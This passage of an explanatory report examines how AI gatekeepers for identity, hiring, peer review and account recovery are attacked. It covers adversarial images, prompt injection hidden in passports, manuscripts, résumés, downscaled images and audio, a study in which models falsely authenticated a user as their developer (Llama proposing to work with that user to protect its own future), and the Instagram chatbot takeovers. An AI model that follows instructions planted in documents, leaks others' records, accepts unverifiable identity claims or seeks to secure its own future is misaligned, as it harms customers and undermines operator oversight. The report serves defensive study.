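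Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, report some of the strongest results for open models. With an ordinary encoder, their model correctly answered 54.5 per cent of questions about unaltered images, and none under their strongest attack. They then used an encoder trained on altered images at a very large scale, and trained the rest of the model on altered images too. This version correctly answered 49.4 per cent of questions about unaltered images and 30.2 per cent under attack, so the attack still reduced its correct answers by about two fifths.

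The order of training matters. When Malik and colleagues applied adversarial training to a model with an ordinary encoder, accuracy on unaltered images fell to 36.5 per cent and accuracy under attack stayed at zero. Even with the best hardened encoder, attacks reduced the share of questions about text in images that the model answered correctly from 42.3 to 17.8 per cent. These attackers could inspect the entire model, so attacking a private model should be harder.

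Hardening can make a model worse at ordinary work. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that hardened versions of CLIP, a widely used encoder, did worse than the ordinary version in most tests with natural variations in images. A hardened gatekeeper could therefore reject more honest customers whose photos are unusual.

A defence that takes less compute is to add random noise to each image before the model receives it, which disrupts the attacker's carefully chosen changes. Malik and colleagues found that this raised an unprotected model's performance under attack from near zero to about that of hardened models, even when the attacker knew to expect noise. It was not effective against an attacker with complete knowledge of the system. Warning the model in the prompt that images might be altered barely helped an unprotected model.

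Other ways of cleaning images are weaker against the newest attacks. Jia and colleagues tested six, including compression and software that removes suspicious patterns, on a smaller set of images and six slightly older commercial models. Their attack succeeded 85.5 per cent of the time without any defence, and between 58.7 and 80.3 per cent of the time with the defences.

Defences against altered images have often turned out weaker than they looked when first published. Zhang and colleagues describe how other researchers broke ten methods for detecting altered images, and later thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020, by adapting their attacks to each one. Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee, but it usually covers only very small changes, and larger ones can still be too small for a person to notice. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial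 attacks and defense* (2026) calls for defences that both strengthen the encoder's coordinates and detect suspicious patterns.

Even if a defence stops 95 per cent of attempts, an attacker who makes 14 independent tries will more likely than not succeed at least once. Zhang and colleagues note that the attacker can make these tries through the model's public interface or a private account, then submit only the image that works.

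Operators can, however, ask the model to describe what it perceives. When Grok recommended a pair of worn-out shoes whose image the researchers had altered to resemble a famous brand, it named that brand in its answer, which could have alerted an attentive user. In the medicine test, an instruction to answer in one sentence removed a similar clue. A gatekeeper that returns only "approve" hides such clues too. If it must first state the name, date and document type it perceives, ordinary software can compare them with the account record.

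## How can a submitted document give orders to the model that checks it?

Prompt injection, unlike an altered image, can work even when the model perceives everything correctly, because the model follows an instruction written in the document.

### Evidence and orders in one input

The operator's instructions and the applicant's documents reach the model in one stream of tokens, and the model has learned only from examples to respect the labels showing where each part came from. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines why attackers still get past those labels.

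When earlier researchers moved instructions from one labelled part of the input to another, the model's output often stayed the same. The model might have identified the source correctly but ignored its lower rank, or it might have mistaken one source for another. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that confusion between sources predicts which attacks succeed.

The model has to read a document to check it, so an operator can't solve the problem by telling the model to ignore what the document says. If a driving licence shows that it expired in March, that should change the verdict. The model has to use the text as evidence without following any orders in it, and it has to tell the two apart within a single stream of text.

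The damage from a successful injection depends on what the model can do. If the model only returns a verdict, the injection produces a wrong verdict, which is serious when that verdict opens an account. If the model can also search a database or change records, the injected text may lead it to misuse those tools, which can do harm even if the model then correctly rejects the applicant.

### A passport that exposed other customers' records

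The best-known example from identity checking involves a hijacked tool. According to the security company Trend Micro (2026), Sean Park of its TrendAI unit presented the example at a San Francisco conference in March 2026.

The researchers built the system themselves, as a proof of concept that copied the stages of a real onboarding check. A customer uploaded a passport image through a web page, and text-recognition software converted the image into text. An AI agent, whose language model received only this text, not the image, picked out fields such as the name and date of birth and saved them in the customer database. The customer then checked the saved details on a confirmation page.

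The researchers hid extra text in the passport image. The recognition software passed it on with the rest of the text, and the agent treated it as part of its processing instructions. The agent then looked up other customers' passport details and copied them into the attacker's record, so the confirmation page displayed them to the attacker.

TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* attributes the flaw to the difference in privileges between the customer and the agent. The customer could only upload a document and view their own details, but the agent could read and change the whole database. TrendAI therefore calls the flaw architectural. A newer model may refuse a particular wording, but the danger remains as long as an agent reads text from outsiders and has access to important data. Conventional security software would have had little to detect, since the agent used only tools and tables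 it had permission to use.

To find out how widespread the weakness was, TrendAI generated 200 hidden texts and tried each on 13 models, for a total of 2,600 runs. Most of the major vendors had at least one model that leaked some or all of the data at least once. A single leak in 200 attempts was enough for a model to count, so this result doesn't show how often a typical attempt would work.

TrendAI did not attack a real bank, and it says the risk to any production system depends on that system's permissions and checks. The demonstration concerned data theft, and the agent extracted details without judging whether the passport was genuine, so the results can't show how often hidden text would make a model accept a false identity.

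In another of TrendAI's tests, a support ticket led an agent to post secret login tokens in a comment thread that the attacker could read. Someone with a valid token can often use an account without passing an identity check, so a support agent with access to tokens can let an attacker bypass a gatekeeper even if the two systems are unconnected.

In *KYC in the age of LLMs*, Bulatov concludes that operators should never let language models read raw identity documents and should use deterministic text recognition instead. He is chief technology officer of a company that sells text-recognition software. He is right that such software doesn't act on the words it reads. But in TrendAI's system, the text recognition worked as intended and passed the hidden words to the agent. Text recognition therefore protects an operator only if no model with powerful tools reads its output.

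### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

Scientific publishing provides more evidence about corrupted verdicts. Conferences and journals ask researchers to review submitted papers, and some reviewers have a language model write the review, often against the rules. In June 2025, some authors were found to have hidden messages to these models in their manuscripts. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 such manuscripts. The hidden messages requested a positive review in ten of them, a recommendation to accept in three, and both in two. In the other three, they gave detailed directions about what to praise.

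At first, it wasn't clear whether these messages had any effect. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tried one on two papers, and the model still listed weaknesses. It had also given both papers average scores of 8 or more without the hidden message, so the scores had little room to rise.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, using 898 papers from two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. Twelve models reviewed the papers with and without a hidden instruction to be positive. Among the papers that each model scored below 8 out of 10 without the instruction, the researchers counted how many rose to 8 or more with it. The share was 67 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, an older model, and between 63 and 69 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, depending on the conference. It was below 2 per cent for GPT-5.4 and no more than 8 per cent at any conference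 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The same attack on the same model can succeed at very different rates on different documents. GPT-4o-mini promoted 94 per cent of its low-scoring papers from NeurIPS 2022 but only 26 per cent of those from ICLR 2025. An operator who tests a gatekeeper on one kind of document can't assume the result applies to another.

Some models were poor gatekeepers even without an attack. Gemini 3 Flash scored only 13 per cent of the ICLR 2025 papers below 8, although the conference had rejected about a quarter of the papers in the sample. The hidden instruction could therefore promote only about 8 per cent of all papers. Weak papers would often have received a high score from this model without it.

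The low figure for GPT-5.4 is encouraging, but Li and colleagues' main experiment used only one blunt instruction. In a follow-up test on Gemini 3 Flash, the wording of the instruction affected success more than any other factor they varied. A determined attacker will try more than one wording, and a model that resists the first may still follow another.

Conferences have both punished the technique and used it themselves. ICLR 2026 classified hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct. ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, hid its own instructions to catch reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers picked two random phrases for each paper from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the file that told any language model to include both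 in its review. The organisers found 795 such reviews, about 1 per cent of the total, by 506 reviewers, and checked each one by hand. They then rejected 497 papers that 398 of these reviewers had submitted.

These 795 reviews are some of the clearest evidence that hidden text works outside the laboratory. In each case, a model followed an instruction from the document and the reviewer submitted the result, apparently without noticing. In the organisers' tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80 per cent of the time. However, the organisers only asked models to include two harmless phrases, and a model may be more likely to do that than to change its verdict.

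Hidden instructions can also cause false rejections when a gatekeeper plants them. NeurIPS 2026 used a similar trap. *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that the reviewer Sören Auer initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had written the hidden text. He withdrew that objection after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading other researchers' discussion of it. Auer also criticizes such traps for treating reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, says researchers there overwhelmingly supported it.

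### Advertisements and job applications

There is much less evidence from advertising. In December 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a scam page selling "military glasses" that contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it as an advertisement. In a heading, Unit 42 calls this the first real-world "bypass" of AI ad review, but it then says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against an ad checker in use. The page does show that at least one scammer expected a language model to review the advertisement and put some effort into deceiving it. In its own survey of the web, Google also describes the injections it found as attempts, and classes some as harmless pranks.

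In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment software company hireEZ. Their detector found hidden text in 2,030 (about 1 per cent). In the larger of the study's two collections, the share was 0.6 to 0.8 per cent from late 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2 per cent in 2024, and fell to 0.67 per cent by late 2025.

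More than 90 per cent of the hidden text consisted of keywords, such as skills or the requirements of the advertised job, with no instructions. Applicants used this trick against ordinary search software before employers widely used language models. Zhang and colleagues count it as prompt injection, but it's closer to false evidence, because it misleads the model about the applicant without giving it instructions. Their figures imply that only about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained a hidden instruction.

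The overall figure of 1 per cent is also uncertain. A manual check suggested that about 14 per cent of the résumés the detector flagged were false positives. The researchers found no hidden text in 100 résumés that their detectors had cleared, but with a sample that small, up to 3 per cent of all the cleared résumés could still contain some. That would be more than the detector found.

Recruitment companies' estimates of how many résumés contain tricks aimed at AI vary widely. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), an article from The New York Times, reports that the hiring platform Greenhouse estimated the share at 1 per cent. The staffing company ManpowerGroup detected hidden text in about 10 per cent of the résumés it scanned with AI, although its head of data science told The Independent that the share of all résumés with hidden text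 was probably in single digits.

None of these figures show whether hidden prompts work. Zhang and colleagues chose not to test them on real hiring systems, and their data did not include hiring decisions. One graduate told The New York Times that she had one interview from about 60 applications before she added hidden prompts, and six from about 30 afterwards. Other applicants lost their chance when a recruiter found the text. These accounts can't separate the effect of the hidden text from luck, timing or the choice of jobs. Applicants still try it, though. *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions* (Srivastava, 2026) describes a hidden prompt in an application for a legal compliance job.

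Controlled experiments show that hidden text can work, at least on some models. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) tested nine models on résumé screening and found that some types of attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026), Baxi, Xu and colleagues asked two models to rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job. When all ten were equally qualified, the one résumé with an added instruction to rank it first rose an average of 4.1 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.4 with GPT-4o-mini.

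Baxi and colleagues then gave five of the ten applicants twice as much experience as the others. When a weaker applicant's résumé contained an instruction, DeepSeek ranked it an average of 6.5 places higher. They say that weaker applicants could "occasionally" outrank stronger ones, which seems to understate the effect. In a pool of ten, a résumé that rises an average of 6.5 places must on average finish around third or fourth place or better, ahead of at least about half of the stronger applicants.

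The advantage disappeared as more applicants used the trick, and with DeepSeek it was close to zero once about 80 per cent did. This is because only one applicant can be first in a ranking. But an identity check can admit everyone who passes, so one attacker's success doesn't reduce another's chances.

Baxi and colleagues also tested a sentence that praised the applicant without telling the model to do anything. With DeepSeek and equally qualified applicants, the praise raised an applicant by 4.2 places, about as much as the instruction did, so a perfect filter for instructions would not have protected the model. The filter would have helped more in the mixed pool, where the praise raised a weaker applicant by 3.0 places and the instruction by 6.5. The praise had little effect on GPT-4o-mini, which was more likely to follow the instruction.

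### When the person and the model see different pictures

Most of these attacks depend on a difference between what a person sees and what the model receives. A file can contain text that is invisible on the page but that software extracts with the rest. A recruiter who opens the file sees an ordinary résumé, while the model receives an extra paragraph.

The same can happen with an image that has no hidden text layer, because software often shrinks large images before passing them to a model. A 4,000 by 3,000 phone photo has 12 million pixels, and a model that takes 896 by 896 images, like the one described earlier, receives about one fifteenth as many. Shrinking combines or discards pixels, so an attacker can prepare a large image in which words appear only after it is shrunk.

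*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, describes successful attacks of this kind on the AI service Genspark and several Google products, including Gemini's web interface and Google Assistant. In one demonstration, a user uploaded an innocent-looking picture to Google's command-line tool, and the model sent the user's calendar data to an attacker. The tool was set to approve such actions without asking. Another Google product showed the user the original picture instead of the smaller version that the model received.

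A human reviewer who checks the uploaded image after a suspicious approval may find nothing wrong with it, because the instruction appears only in the shrunken version that the model received. An operator who wants to investigate mistakes later would need to keep that version. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and always showing users the image that the model receives. It considers it more important that text in an image should never be able to trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit approval.

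Attackers can also try to convey an instruction through near-invisible changes to an image, without readable words. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies of such attacks. Like the adversarial images that make a model break its rules, these attacks have not transferred reliably to private models in earlier studies, so readable text is probably the more practical threat to a commercial gatekeeper.

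Liu and colleagues tested whether a person near a phone could use sound to slip instructions to a voice-controlled agent while its owner was speaking to it. They created 2,160 recordings, some designed to be inaudible and others to sound like noise or speech the owner wouldn't understand, and tested 11 agents. The attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 69 per cent of the time on average. These tests used simulated tools, and the researchers warn that a real product wouldn't necessarily carry out the same actions. They also confirmed selected attacks on a commercial smartphone with a built-in AI agent.

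In the examples from hiring and publishing, the person who submits the document is the attacker. An audio attack can come from a bystander, so it also threatens honest customers. If a customer calls a bank's voice agent from a café, the agent also picks up what other people there say. Liu and colleagues propose separating the voices and checking whether each command comes from the same speaker as the rest of the conversation. They report detection accuracy of up to 96 per cent, but more false alarms when several people were talking, which is when the customer most needs the check.

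### Why SQL injection had a cure

Programmers have faced a similar problem with SQL, a language that programs use to query databases. A carelessly written program pastes a visitor's input into a SQL command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can change what the command does. This is called SQL injection, and attackers have used it for nearly 30 years to read or change entire databases.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the input separately. The program gives the database a command that is complete except for a gap, then supplies the visitor's input to fill it. The database treats the input only as data, so nothing an attacker enters can become part of the command.

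In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that comparing the two attacks gives developers false confidence. A database handles commands and data through separate mechanisms, but a language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens before it. A program therefore can't insert a passport's text in a way that guarantees the model won't treat it as an instruction. For this reason, David C thinks developers may never eliminate prompt injection the way they eliminated SQL injection.

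*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of such attacks is impossible in a model that represents instructions and data in the same way, unless something enforces a separation between them. Ordinary computers also keep programs and data in the same memory, and they became safer only when engineers added protections to the hardware, the operating system and programming languages. Training can make a simple attack fail most of the time, as GPT-5.4's results show, but the proof implies that no amount of training can give such a language model the guarantee that a parameterised query gives a database.

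Researchers are still trying to strengthen the separation between instructions and data. *LTBD* (2026) trains four special markers that show a model where trusted instructions and untrusted data begin and end, without changing the rest of the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls markers and labels useful engineering but says they don't create a hard security boundary. It suggests more ambitious approaches, such as blocks of text that the model can read but not act on, or a separate program that decides which content may authorise an action.

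Even a gatekeeper model that completely separates instructions from data can reach the wrong verdict if a document falsely states that another department has already verified the applicant. A database can store that statement without becoming less secure, but a gatekeeper has to decide whether the statement is true.

David C proposes treating the model as a "confused deputy", a term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable", so he thinks developers should limit what a confused model can do. One rule he cites is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the text it is reading. Under this rule, the hidden text in TrendAI's demonstration could have made the agent open only the record of the customer who uploaded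 the passport.

An applicant has no authority to approve their own application, so under the rule, a model that has read the applicant's documents shouldn't have that authority either, which is awkward for a gatekeeper.

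## Can a person talk a model into accepting a false identity?

An impostor who can chat with a gatekeeper model may get past it by claiming a false identity, giving a reason to accept the claim, and trying again after a refusal. They may not need a forged document or a hidden instruction.

### A test that the model writes and grades

In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) of Purdue University tried to convince each of five language models that the user was one of its developers. They used ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus and Mistral Medium 3.5 through their ordinary chat interfaces, and ran Llama 3.2, a small open model, on a Windows computer.

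The user first claimed to have helped build the model. None of the five models accepted the claim. The four chat services replied that they couldn't verify it from a conversation, and Llama continued to withhold internal information.

The user then asked the model to write ten questions that would distinguish an original developer from an ordinary user, and to give a verdict of "verified", "not verified" or "cannot verify". Claude refused to run the test because it had nothing to check the answers against. ChatGPT asked questions but treated them as a test of knowledge, and gave the verdict "cannot verify".

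Qwen and Mistral wrote questions about things only an insider should know, such as undisclosed training data and internal tools. Abbas and Xu had prepared answers outside the model by combining published information about each model family with detailed engineering explanations. Qwen judged that the answers went beyond ordinary public knowledge, declared the user verified and welcomed them back to the team. Mistral also declared the user verified.

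The conversation with Llama was longer and began with questions about its internal design. Llama never used the word "verified", but it accepted the user as its original developer and proposed that they work together to protect its future. It also claimed it could directly see its own settings and the machines it ran on. Some of these claims contradicted the actual setup, since Llama described cloud servers but was running on a Windows computer. Abbas and Xu therefore treat the claims as inventions, not leaked secrets.

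### Why such a test can't establish identity

Abbas and Xu call the test a "model-issued pseudo-credential" and the mistaken acceptance "conversational false authentication". They describe the procedure in three steps, where M is the model, U the user and R the role that the user claims:

M(R) → Q, U(Q) → A, M(Q, A) → Auth_M(U, R).

The model generates questions from the role a user claims, then uses the user's answers to conclude that the user holds that role. The procedure is circular because the model supplies the questions, the standard for a good answer and the verdict, with no outside evidence.

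A bank that asks for the amount of a customer's last payment can check the answer against its records. Mistral's test was to name an undisclosed dataset, but the model had no record of the right answer, so it could only check whether the reply sounded like something a developer would say. Such a test might reject a real developer whose true answer is surprising and accept a well-prepared impostor.

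The value of a test depends on how much more often genuine claimants pass it than impostors do:

odds after passing = odds before × P(pass | genuine) / P(pass | impostor).

Suppose one in every 1,000 people who claim to be a developer is telling the truth. If prepared impostors pass the model's test as often as developers do, only one in 1,000 of those who pass is a developer, so the test doesn't help identify them. The model has no information about what impostors can find out, so it can't estimate how often they pass. Qwen accepted the answers to its questions as evidence of insider knowledge, although outsiders had supplied them.

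Asking harder questions doesn't stop an impostor, according to Abbas and Xu, because nothing ties an answer to a particular person. The impostor can get a convincing answer from public documents, leaked material, a colleague or another language model.

An operator could create the same problem by accident. If it tells a support model to "verify the customer's identity" but gives it no customer records, the model may ask a few questions and accept any plausible answers. Abbas and Xu didn't test this, and the user in their study explicitly asked for a quiz. If the model had access to customer records, it could check the answers against them, but an impostor who has bought or stolen the customer's personal details could still pass.

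### Accepted as a developer, but with no new permissions

Abbas and Xu also asked Qwen and Mistral whether the user's new status changed anything, such as which tools the user could control or what confidential information the model would disclose. Both models said it didn't. After accepting the user as its developer, Llama still refused to reveal server names, internal network addresses and secret keys. Abbas and Xu conclude that a model can misidentify someone and still judge correctly what that person is allowed to do.

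This is reassuring, but the evidence for it is thin. Qwen and Mistral only described what they would do, and a model's description of its own permissions may be wrong. None of the models had sensitive tools to misuse. Llama's refusals are evidence of actual behaviour, but it was running on a home computer and may have had no such secrets to reveal.

The separation also matters less for account recovery than for a claim to be a developer. A chat service has no reason to give developers extra powers through the public chat window, so a user who falsely claims to be one gains nothing by being believed. But a recovery service is meant to restore access to an account's owner, so once it accepts an impostor as the owner, its ordinary policy permits the reset.

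A mistaken belief can also cause harm later. Many applications save conversation summaries for the model to use in future. If a summary records that the user is a "verified developer", another part of the system may treat this as an established fact, although its only source is the model. Abbas and Xu warn that this could happen but did not observe it. They recommend recording who issued each statement about a user's identity and never letting text from the user or the model change that record, which requires enforcement outside the model.

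The study is also small. Abbas and Xu report one outcome for each model and don't say how many times they ran each test. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so three acceptances from five models don't imply a 60 per cent success rate. Abbas and Xu also don't report what happened when a user gave poor answers, so it's unclear whether Qwen and Mistral would have rejected anyone. The study does show that some current models can make this mistake.

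### Trusting what users say about themselves

Abbas and Xu cite several earlier studies of models' more general tendency to trust users. Kulkarni and Tawade (2026) describe an "authorization verification gap", in which a model changes its behaviour because of a claimed identity or permission that it can't check. In *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied how models give too much weight to information from the user. Sharma and colleagues (2024) studied sycophancy, models' tendency to fit their answers to the user's beliefs.

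In the Purdue results, the models that failed did so only after the user had changed the task from believing a claim to running a technical test. Each step looked reasonable, since a model can write technical questions and judge whether the answers make technical sense, but the models mistakenly treated a good grade as proof of identity. Simple deference doesn't fully explain these failures, because a model that deferred to anyone claiming authority would have accepted the developer at once.

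Other researchers have found that models also become more likely to break their rules over several turns of conversation. *Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025), another study that Abbas and Xu cite, examines such attacks. An operator who tests a gatekeeper model only with opening claims could therefore get a misleading result, since all five models in the Purdue study would have passed that test.

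A claim to be the model's developer is also unusual enough to arouse suspicion. Recovery requests are harder to judge, because most people who say they have lost their phone or access to their old email account are probably telling the truth. A model that treated such stories as warning signs would turn away customers it should help. In the phone-permission study described earlier, some models granted access for flimsy reasons even though nobody was trying to deceive them.

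### The Instagram takeovers

In 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts through a support chatbot, apparently without having to pass any test at all.

Meta had introduced AI to address a real problem with account recovery. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, quotes another security blog's complaint that owners could spend weeks trying to recover a locked account. In December 2025, Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) announced that AI had helped raise the "relative success rate" of recovering hacked accounts by more than 30 per cent in the US and Canada. This could mean, for example, a rise from 30 to 39 per cent of attempts, or from 60 to 78 per cent. Meta did not give the starting rate or say how many impostors had succeeded.

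Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, is the most detailed official explanation of the takeovers. People locked out of Instagram could ask an AI-assisted tool, High Touch Support, to email them a password reset link. The system should have rejected a request if the email address given had never belonged to the account. Instead, it sent the link to that address, and whoever received it could choose a new password.

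The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the breach to 17 April and Meta's discovery of it to 31 May, 44 days later. Attackers may have known about the weakness earlier, because Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites a report that Telegram users had discussed it since March.

The attacks became widely known at the end of May, when hackers posted pro-Iranian messages from the accounts of the Obama White House, inactive since 2017, and a senior US Space Force official. Other victims included the cosmetics chain Sephora and the home security company SimpliSafe. Some attackers wanted short usernames, which collectors buy. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers claimed the names they had taken were worth more than half a million dollars.

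### How many accounts?

Meta told Maine's attorney general that the breach affected 20,225 people, 30 of them in Maine. In its letter to Nebraska, which concerns 37 users there, Meta says it counted users whose password someone had reset through the tool, who had not turned on two-factor authentication, and whose account an unauthorized person had probably entered. Meta calls the count an upper bound because the person who logged in may sometimes have been the real owner. SecurityWeek reports that Meta gave Maine the same explanation.

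Some news reports presented this maximum as a minimum. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, first reported the letter to Maine and gave the number as "at least 20,225". The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* (2026) used the same phrase, but also reported that Meta considered the figure an upper bound.

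Isaac and Tan (2026) report a larger figure in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, a New York Times article based on internal Meta documents. They write that the attacks affected about 34,000 accounts, that hackers got into 20,000 of these, and that hackers took over and changed the usernames of more than 3,500 accounts. They don't explain what happened to the other 14,000. Attackers may have reset the passwords of many of them without managing to log in, which would make the two totals compatible.

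If all 20,225 cases were real takeovers, attackers took over an average of about 450 accounts a day. A routine count of reset links sent to addresses that weren't on the account could have exposed the problem early, because there should have been none.

In its March announcement, Meta described an AI system that had prevented an account takeover by detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. But Engadget reports that the Instagram attackers disguised their location to match the owner's, which would have removed the first of these warning signs. Meta had also written in December that its recovery systems were getting better at recognising familiar locations, but a location is weak evidence of identity if an outsider can fake it.

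### Did the attackers persuade the chatbot?

Most press reports describe the takeovers as a deception. Krebs on Security writes that attackers could "trick" the chatbot, and security experts told Reuters (2026) that the attackers had persuaded it to reset passwords without an independent identity check. Meta disagrees, saying in its letter that the tool "functioned as intended" and that a bug in separate code caused the failure. Its spokesperson Andy Stone told Isaac and Tan that some internal checks had failed but that the AI agent was not at fault.

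The published evidence shows little sign of persuasion. One video described in 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* shows an attacker making a short, polite request without an elaborate cover story. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, thinks the attack hardly qualifies as prompt injection. He blames Meta's decision to connect its support system to a chatbot that could take a user through the entire recovery process.

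The two explanations can both be partly right. The attacker asked the chatbot for something it should not have provided, and the chatbot passed the request to software that should have blocked it but didn't. The explanations differ over which component was supposed to check whether the attacker owned the account. If Meta expected the model to check, the model failed. If the model was only supposed to collect an email address and pass it on, the code was responsible for the check, and the model could work correctly while an impostor took the account. Meta's letter doesn't describe the model's instructions, so outsiders can't tell how far "as intended" excuses the design.

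Sending the same request to the same code from an ordinary web form could settle the question. If that also produced a reset link, the chatbot's compliance made no difference. Meta has the information to answer this but doesn't do so in its letter.

### What each explanation implies for repair

If attackers had talked the model into a mistake, Meta could train it to refuse suspicious requests more often, rewrite its instructions or add a filter for manipulative messages. Fewer attacks might then succeed, but attackers could keep looking for wording that still worked.

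A missing comparison is much easier to repair. Software can check whether two email addresses match, and the result doesn't depend on how the request is worded. Engineers can test the check by requesting a reset to an unregistered address and confirming that no link goes out. Once the check works, even a model that accepts an impostor's claims can't send the link to the wrong address by this route.

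Meta promised to check email addresses against existing account information before starting any reset, and to have this check in place before relaunching the tool.

However, the check may not cover everything the chatbot did. According to Krebs on Security, the attackers' video shows the chatbot linking a new email address to an existing account and then sending a code there. A new address cannot match the one on file, but real owners sometimes need to add one, for example after losing access to an old work email. These owners are among the people who most need a recovery service.

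If Meta rejects every address that isn't already on the account, it blocks the attack but can't help these owners by email. If it makes exceptions, it needs other evidence that the person owns the account. An attacker could again persuade a model that decides on exceptions based on the customer's story, even after Meta fixes the original bug. Evidence such as a passkey, a cryptographic key stored on the owner's device, would avoid this if the owner still has the device.

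### Did two-factor authentication hold?

Two-factor authentication requires proof beyond the password, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Early reports disagreed about whether it had stopped the attackers. The Decoder first reported that they had bypassed it entirely, and CPO Magazine reported that some victims said the same.

Later evidence suggests instead that two-factor authentication prevented the takeovers. Meta states in its letter that attackers could log in only if the owner had not turned it on. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers who released the video also said that their method failed against protected accounts, and they had little reason to understate what they could do. On 10 June, Engadget corrected its article to say that attackers had targeted protected accounts with password resets but had not taken them over.

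The correction suggests how the confusion arose. The faulty tool could reset a protected account's password, so an owner whose old password stopped working might conclude that the protection had failed, even though the attacker still lacked the second proof of identity.

Meta's count of 20,225 accounts excludes those with two-factor authentication, so it can't show whether attackers entered any of them. The victims' claims remain unconfirmed, though statements from Meta and the attackers make a general bypass unlikely.

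The protection worked because the recovery tool could replace only one of the two proofs of identity. If a human or AI support agent can also turn off two-factor authentication for a customer who has lost their phone, an impostor who deceives that agent can get past both.

### What Meta did afterwards

Meta states that on the day it discovered the attacks, it disabled the support tool, removed the faulty code and cancelled all the reset links the code had generated. It also required every potentially affected account to pass a security check before anyone could use it again, told the owners to reset their passwords, and began a review of similar recovery systems on its other platforms. The Maine listing gives 19 June as the date for notifying users and records that Meta did not offer them identity theft protection.

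The attackers may still have copied personal data before they lost access. Meta doesn't know what they viewed, but the accounts contained private messages, phone numbers and dates of birth. An impostor could use these details to answer security questions at another company.

Internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw suggest a narrower response than the letter does. In them, Meta employees agreed to "leave all products on" and pause one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram password. The two accounts agree if that experiment was the tool Meta disabled, but the names differ and Isaac and Tan don't say whether it was. The documents do show that Meta kept its other AI support channels open while still looking for similar faults.

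It's also uncertain whether the attacks stopped immediately. According to *this week in security*, some people said the hacks were continuing while Instagram was reportedly sending victims password reset notices in early June. Some of these people may have been hacked earlier and only then found out.

### Would a human help desk have done better?

The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* asserts that a human support agent would have verified the caller's identity before changing the email address. But Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that attackers can manipulate human support staff into giving them access to someone else's account, and that chatbots are just as eager to help and just as vulnerable to trickery. Neither report gives figures on how often human staff and chatbots fall for the same story.

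If Meta's explanation is correct, replacing the chatbot with a person might not have prevented the takeovers. A support worker who typed the attacker's address into the same faulty software would also have sent the link, unless they noticed the address was wrong. Some would have noticed, especially when a stranger asked for the Obama White House's account. But people who handle many routine requests can stop paying attention. In Anthropic's experiment with coding sessions, described earlier, human testers stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. They were approving commands rather than checking identities, so the result gives only a general reason to doubt human reviewers.

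Scale is a clearer difference. An attacker who phones a help desk takes up an employee's time with every attempt, and the next employee may be more careful. Meta's assistant typically replied in under five seconds. Every conversation led to the same faulty software, so instructions that worked for one attacker could work for others who read them on Telegram. This uniformity also makes repairs easier, since Meta could close this route for everyone with one code change, while a company with thousands of support workers would have to retrain them all.

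The victims also needed a help desk, but people who had lost their accounts told 404 Media that they had no way to take their problem to a human. CPO Magazine quoted one user who described spending six hours looking for human support and receiving four broken links from the AI. If an attacker has replaced the email address on file, even a working email check will reject the real owner and send the reset link to the attacker.

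## How are conventional face and document checks spoofed and tested?

The Instagram attackers never had to show a face or a document. Many services ask for both, and were checking them with specialised software long before they used language models. In 2002, Tsutomu Matsumoto and colleagues showed that artificial fingerprints could fool commercial fingerprint readers. In 2016, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues showed that specially printed glasses could make face recognition software identify the wearer as someone else. Standardised error measures and independent tests now make it possible to compare how well conventional checks resist attack.

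### The steps of a remote check, and where attacks enter

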